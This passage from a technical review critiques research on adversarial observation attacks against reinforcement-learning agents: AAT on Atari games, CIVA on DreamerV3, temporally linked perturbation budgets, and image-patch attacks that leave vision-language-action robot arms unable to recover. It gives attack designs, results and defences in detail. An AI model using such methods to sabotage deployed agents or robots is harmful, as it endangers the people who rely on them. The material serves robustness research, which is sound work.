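As published, this formula gives the reward the wrong sign. He and colleagues define r_t as the victim's reward and do not mention reversing it. Taken literally, Q then estimates how well the victim will do, and a high advantage marks the perturbations that help the victim most. A simpler variant of AAT, which uses a sum of rewards instead of advantages, does reverse the order. It replaces each reward with its logarithm to base ½, so a reward of 1 becomes 0 and a reward of 0.25 becomes 2. He and colleagues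 may use the converted reward in Q as well, but the conversion works only for rewards above 0 and up to 1, and Pong's rewards are −1, 0 and 1. AAT does lower its victims' scores, so the program presumably uses the right sign.

There is a second problem with the critics' inputs. If a is the action the victim took under attack, as in the recordings, then the reward and the next state depend only on s and a. Since Q already has both, the perturbation is useful to it only as evidence of which attack method produced the episode, and so of what will happen next. The advantage would measure the harm done by the perturbation itself only if a were something else, such as the action the victim would have taken without the attack.

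Critics often overestimate perturbations that are rare in the data, so He and colleagues replace A with a weighted advantage:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5 and an advantage of 100 becomes 0.99. The result never exceeds 1/λ. This limits how far one extreme estimate can distort training, but it preserves the order of the estimates, so a harmless perturbation that the critic wrongly ranks first stays first.

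He and colleagues also present a theorem that the weighted advantage improves the attack's guaranteed performance. The theorem assumes that weighting does not increase the estimation error, but weighting can increase it. If the true advantage is 10 and the critic estimates it perfectly, the weighted value with λ = 1 is 0.91, an error of 9.09. Their experiments are more persuasive. Against the DQN victim in Breakout, weighting lowered the score under attack from 8.97 to 6.56 when the attacker had white-box access and from 35.32 to 28.32 when it did not.

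### Results in Breakout and other games

The table shows average scores over ten runs in Breakout. TSGE is He and colleagues' name for the two-stage attack of Qiaoben and colleagues, in which the victim imitates an agent trained to play badly.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.83 | 426.58 | 355.83 | 426.58 |
| FGSM | 34.30 | 40.56 | 118.32 | 130.26 |
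| PA-AD | 46.35 | 65.73 | 98.48 | 99.87 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 32.44 | 38.21 | 40.60 | 48.23 |
| TSGE | 6.42 | 34.32 | 43.73 | 89.36 |
| AAT | 6.56 | 6.88 | 28.32 | 20.21 |

AAT and TSGE did equally well against the DQN victim with white-box access, although TSGE has no memory. AAT was clearly stronger against PPO. It was also stronger in the black-box setting, where its perturbations seem to transfer better from a substitute to the real victim.

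He and colleagues state that AAT outperforms existing reward-based attacks by about 3 per cent, but they do not explain how they calculated this. The figure may come from the Breakout results. Averaged over the four white-box victims, AAT removed 2.8 percentage points more of the normal score than the best rival reward-based attack on each victim.

The advantage is smaller in the other games. When the attacks had white-box access to DQN victims, another attack produced a slightly lower score than AAT in five of the six games: FGSM in Chopper Command and Seaquest, TSGE in Breakout and Qbert, and PA-AD in Pong. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. Against Pong agents trained with three kinds of defence, AAT produced the lowest score in eight of 12 cases.

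The black-box results for Seaquest, Qbert and Space Invaders are unreliable. Nearly all the averages are identical to the white-box ones, which suggests a copying error. In the main comparison, the DQN victim's score in Qbert under AAT is 50.56 for both black-box and white-box access, but a separate test in the same paper gives a black-box score of 598.55.

### How much depends on the recordings

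AAT's results also depend on having recordings of successful attacks. He and colleagues trained it on three sets of 20,000 episodes. In the "expert" set, FGSM had cut the victim's reward by more than 80 per cent, and in the "medium" set the cut was between 50 and 80 per cent. The "random" set contained random perturbations that had cut the reward by at most half. These are the scores of DQN victims:

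| Game | No attack | Expert data | Medium data | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 2385.32 | 359.82 | 367.41 | 2325.65 |
| Qbert | 17890.93 | 236.89 | 379.46 | 5020.57 |

When trained on random data, AAT had almost no effect in Seaquest, and the TRPO and PPO victims scored higher under attack than without it. The weighted advantage was meant to let AAT combine the effective parts of weak attacks into a strong one, and AAT trained on medium data nearly matched AAT trained on expert data. But random perturbations rarely contain effective parts, and AAT learns only from recorded data, so it cannot search for them as SA-RL and PA-AD can.

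Even the expert data produced a weak attack in Seaquest. After training on FGSM's most successful episodes, AAT left the DQN victim with about 20 times the 17.35 points that FGSM itself left in the main comparison. In that comparison, AAT had twice as many episodes, from five different attacks, and left the victim with 18.34 points.

### Does memory explain the difference?

The best evidence that AAT benefits from its memory is an experiment in which He and colleagues varied the window lengths. They attacked a Hopper agent trained with D4PG, a relative of DDPG, and averaged the reward over ten runs for each choice of windows. A lower reward means a stronger attack.

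| Three windows, in steps | Longest window | Victim's reward | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 583.1 | 89 ms |
| 2, 4, 8 | 8 | 629.8 | 90 ms |
| 5, 10, 15 | 15 | 235.6 | 119 ms |
| 8, 12, 16 | 16 | 209.3 | 298 ms |
| 5, 10, 20 | 20 | 118.3 | 125 ms |
| 8, 16, 32 | 32 | 108.7 | 356 ms |

He and colleagues say that windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps gave the best average reward, but windows of 8, 16 and 32 steps did slightly more damage and took nearly three times as long to compute. (They do not explain why these times are so much longer than the 2.1 milliseconds they report elsewhere for a perturbation in Hopper.) They attribute the differences in damage to combining several time scales, but the length of the longest window accounts for most of them. The two attacks that looked back eight steps or less left the victim with at least 580 points, while the two that looked back 20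 steps or more left it with less than 120.

A longer history therefore helped in this task. The victim's memory does not explain this, because the victim's input covers only four frames and even the shortest history in the table is longer than that. Hidden parts of the state are also unlikely to explain the whole effect, because four images show a robot's position and movement fairly well.

Easier training better explains the benefit of a long history. The recordings mix five attacks, and the earlier perturbations in an episode show which attack produced them. A network given these perturbations can continue the same attack, whereas a network given only the current state may learn an average of several attacks that is weaker than any of them. If this explanation is right, the benefit should shrink when all the recordings come from one attack.

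None of the published tests isolates the effect of memory. He et al. compared their three windows with a single ordinary attention mechanism, but both versions use the history. The closest test compares AAT with BCQ, a standard method for learning from recordings that chooses actions from the current state alone. AAT did more damage than BCQ in Seaquest and Qbert after training on the same 10,000 medium episodes, but the two methods also differ in their networks, training losses and use of the advantage. A cleaner experiment would train AAT twice on the same data, once with the earlier steps blanked out, and attack both a memoryless victim and a recurrent one.

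PA-AD's poor results do not show that memory helps either. He and colleagues attribute them to PA-AD choosing each perturbation independently of earlier ones. FGSM also chooses each perturbation independently, yet it did more damage than PA-AD to all four white-box victims in Breakout. PA-AD had beaten FGSM in every Atari test by Sun and colleagues. It finds its perturbations with the same kind of gradient step as FGSM, so a well-trained version should rarely do worse.

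The difference may come from the setup. Sun and colleagues limited each pixel to a change of at most 0.005, while He and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 1.5. Spread evenly over 28,224 pixel values between 0 and 1, that is about 0.009 per value, so PA-AD was tested under a different kind of limit from the one Sun and colleagues used, and probably a looser one. The victim agents also differed. He and colleagues describe AAT's settings in detail but do not report how long they trained PA-AD or how they tuned it. This may matter because most of PA-AD's earlier training runs on robots produced attacks far weaker than its best.

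### Attacking a world model

DreamerV3 is a more suitable victim for testing whether the effects of successive perturbations build up. It learns a world model, a network that predicts how its environment will develop, and keeps a recurrent internal state that it updates with every image. It chooses actions from this state, so a perturbed image can influence its behaviour long after the image has gone. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) attacked DreamerV3 with perturbations that all come from a small set of patterns.

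The attacker lets the victim play normally for 200 steps. On each of the next 600 frames, it uses eight gradient steps to find the perturbation that most lowers the critic's estimate of V. Each perturbation has 12,288 numbers, one for each colour value in a 64 by 64 image. A standard decomposition of the 600 perturbations gives the 32 directions that best describe them. According to Wang and colleagues, these directions account for over 95 per cent of the perturbations' total squared size, because all the gradients pass through the same critic and compact internal state.

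During the attack, the attacker searches only for 32 coefficients, α, which set how much of each direction to add. The attacker also smooths them over time:

$$\alpha_t = 0.75\,\alpha_{t-1} + 0.25\,\alpha_t^{*}$$

where α* is the result of the search on the current frame. This is the running average from the earlier example with different numbers, applied to the perturbation instead of the victim's memory. A constant perturbation passes through at full strength, while one that alternates in sign shrinks to a seventh of its size.

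All the attacks could change each colour value by up to 24 of 255 levels, far more than in most of the Atari experiments. Each result is an average of five episodes, with the attack starting at step 200 of 1,000.

| Attack | Walker | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952.25 | 21.0 | 10.1 |
| Maximal action difference | 934.71 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| One fixed perturbation | 730.86 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
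| CIVA | 703.97 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

In Walker, CIVA lowered the reward by 26.07 per cent, a single fixed perturbation by 23.25 per cent, and the maximal action difference attack by only 1.84 per cent. If the agent earns reward at a steady rate, it had already earned about a fifth of the total when the attack began, so CIVA removed roughly a third of the rest.

Although the fixed perturbation is the same on every frame, it came close to CIVA in Walker and equalled it in Crafter, a survival game with rare rewards. The running-average model predicts this for a victim with a memory. In Pong, however, the maximal action difference attack did far more damage than the fixed perturbation, even though that attack's perturbations changed much more from frame to frame. CIVA's small lead in Walker may be chance, since there were only five episodes per method and no reported spread.

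Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately in Walker. Replacing the 32 directions with random ones reduced the loss from 26.07 to 6.90 per cent. Searching over all pixels, without smoothing, gave a loss of 12.61 per cent. Removing only the smoothing gave 26.84 per cent, slightly more than the full attack. CIVA's strength therefore comes from its choice of directions. The smoothing mainly makes the perturbations steadier and less conspicuous. Even without smoothing, each search starts from the previous coefficients, so each perturbation still depends on earlier ones.

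Wang and colleagues also compared CIVA with an attack they call PA-AD, which lowered the reward by 17.38 per cent in Walker and 19.05 per cent in Pong. They describe this attacker as a network that outputs the perturbation directly and learns from the victim's reward. That is the design of SA-RL, which works badly on images, so the comparison provides little evidence about PA-AD.

### Lowering V when the victim has a memory

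CIVA searches for images that lower V. This is the wrong target for a memoryless victim, because the search finds images of situations that would be bad if they were real, rather than images that make the victim take bad actions in the true state. The target is somewhat more reasonable for a victim with memory, because a false image changes the internal state that the victim uses to choose later actions. A lasting false impression of danger can therefore cause many wrong actions.

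The original objection still applies because a low V does not guarantee a harmful action. Wang and colleagues themselves write that lowering V leads to worse actions only indirectly.

DreamerV3's world model offers a way to aim at the actions themselves. The attacker could keep a second copy of the internal state, z, and update it only with true images. For each candidate perturbation, the attacker would find the action ã that the deceived victim would take, and use the world model to predict what that action would lead to from z:

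$$\hat{r}(z, \tilde{a}) + \gamma V(\hat{z}')$$

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and ẑ′ is the predicted next internal state. Minimising this quantity would correspond to minimising Q in the true state. The quantity would still be a clean value and would leave out the effect of the false image on the victim's later decisions. To include that effect, the attacker would have to predict several steps ahead with both copies, which would take more computation per frame.

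### Budgets that link one step to the next

Some perturbations, such as a drifting sensor fault, cannot change quickly, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection may also avoid sudden jumps. (In tests by He and colleagues, automatic detectors generally caught AAT's smaller perturbations less often than FGSM's.) If the change between successive perturbations is limited, each perturbation restricts the choice of the next, even when the victim has no memory.

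In an invented example, each perturbation can be −1, 0 or 1, and it can change by at most 1 per step. In the first state, −1 reduces the victim's reward by 2 and the other choices have no effect. In the second state, only 1 does harm, reducing the reward by 10. An attacker that chooses −1 first cannot choose 1 next, so choosing 0 and then 1 is better. Because the previous perturbation limits the attacker's options, it has to be part of the attacker's state, just as the number of remaining attacks does under an episode budget.

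Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied budgets of this kind in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, which treats robust training as a game between the agent and the attacker. In February 2026, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, applied the idea to safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must keep its cost low as well as its reward high. Their limit loosens as the attack goes on:

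$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\epsilon}_t, \qquad \bar{\epsilon}_t = \bar{\epsilon}_{t-1} + \alpha \|p_{t-1}\|$$

Here p_t is the perturbation at step t and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each perturbation increases the allowed change by a fraction of its own size, and the allowed change never decreases.

This rule can eventually stop restricting the attacker. Suppose that no perturbation may be larger than 0.05, that the allowed change starts at 0.01 and that α is 0.1. If the attacker always uses perturbations of the maximum size, the allowed change grows by 0.005 per step. After 18 steps it reaches 0.1, which is enough to go from -0.05 to 0.05. From then on, the rule no longer links the steps, and an attacker facing a memoryless victim can again ignore earlier perturbations.

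To train a robust agent without simulating an attacker, Xu and colleagues estimate the highest cost an attack could cause:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q_c(s', a')\right]$$

Ω(s′) is the set of actions that observations within the budget can induce in the next state. The equation is the same as the one for attacked value, with cost in place of lost reward. The critic does not receive the previous perturbation, so it cannot represent the limit on how much the perturbation changes between steps. It instead estimates the cost under an attacker with a separate budget at each step. That attacker has more options, so the estimate is safe for the linked case but may be too high. The printed training loss has a minimum where this equation has a maximum, which is probably a misprint because it would produce the lowest cost instead of the highest.

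Training also penalises strong correlation between rewards from step to step and sudden changes in how varied the rewards are. Xu and colleagues intend this to stop attackers from learning the reward function from past rewards. However, none of the four attackers in their tests has to do this, since two use the agent's critics, one uses only its policy and one perturbs at random.

They tested their agents on four tasks against an attack they call worst-case. It chooses actions with a low Q_r − λQ_c, where Q_r estimates reward, Q_c estimates cost and λ is below 1. The table shows results for agents trained with TCRL, whose cost without an attack was zero in every task.

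| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, linked attack | Cost, linked attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 669.34 | 709.40 | 3.84 | 15.56 |
| Ball-Run | 1031.59 | 1154.93 | 1.56 | 6.62 |
| Car-Circle | 160.51 | 177.19 | 2.38 | 7.58 |
| Car-Run | 759.92 | 899.87 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The costs are low compared with those of an agent with no robust training, which had a cost of 241.54 under the linked attack in Ball-Run. The maximum-cost attack caused more cost than the linked attack in all four tasks, as expected, because it can change its perturbation freely.

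The rewards are harder to accept as the result of a worst-case attack, because they rose in all four tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their agents' cautious behavior, which they say helps under attack. But the attacker could have left every observation unchanged, and that would have better served its objective of lowering reward minus λ times cost. In Car-Run, the agent under attack had a reward of 899.87 and a cost of 0.18, so for any λ below 1 this quantity was at least 899.69, compared with 759.92 if the attacker had done nothing. The same holds in the other three tasks, going by the episode totals. A poor critic can make an agent look robust by misdirecting the attack, and that may have happened here. An attacker that learned from reward, with the previous perturbation and the current limit among its inputs, would be a better test.

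### Harm that remains after the attack

A victim may be unable to recover even when the attacker stops. If an attack lasts n steps, the victim's expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n V(s_n)\right]$$

The sum is the reward the victim earns during the attack. The last term is the clean value of the state the victim is in when the attack ends, which can be low even if little went wrong during the attack.

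In *Beyond Patch Removal* (September 2026), Wu, Guo and colleagues measured this last term for robot arms. (They are a different group from Wu, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 survey of attacks and defences.) The victims were vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attacker placed a 50-by-50-pixel square in the images from both cameras. The attacker optimised the square's pattern beforehand and kept it the same throughout the episode.

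The main victim, OpenVLA-OFT, plans its movements in 0.4-second chunks of eight actions. Wu and colleagues let the attack run for a certain number of chunks after it first had a measurable effect, then removed the square and recorded how often the robot still completed its task in the remaining time. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this recovery rate is the average clean value of the states the attack produced.

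For a fair comparison, the simulation had to resume exactly where it had stopped. The simulator's standard saved state omitted, among other things, the gripper's current command, and this omission alone could change the robot's next action. Wu and colleagues added the missing information and checked that resumed episodes reproduced the original ones.

They also ran three controls to separate the effect of the attack from that of errors in general. The first added random errors to the robot's actions, equal in size to those the attack had caused, with a new direction for every chunk. The second added errors of the same size but kept their direction fixed for the whole episode. The third used a square with a random pattern. The table gives the recovery rates on a set of long tasks.

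| Chunks after the attack took effect | Attack | Errors in one direction | Errors in changing directions | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After five chunks, or two seconds, the robot recovered in only 25 of 69 episodes, compared with 60 and 62 after equally large errors in random directions. The attack had moved the arm or the objects into positions from which the policy could not finish the task, which the random errors seldom did.

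These results also bear on the argument about memory. Errors that kept the same direction were strongly correlated over time, but after five chunks the recovery rate was only three percentage points lower than with errors that changed direction. The harmful attack used a fixed pattern and no memory. Its effects lasted because the robot's actions had changed the physical world, and the current state already included those changes.

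As a defence, Wu and colleagues trained an additional component on states that the attack had produced, choosing those in which the robot would succeed if the square disappeared but fail if it stayed. The component makes the policy act as it would without the square, even when the square is visible. It raised the success rate on the long tasks from 7.7 to 47.4 per cent when it took over one chunk after the attack took effect, but helped much less when it took over later.
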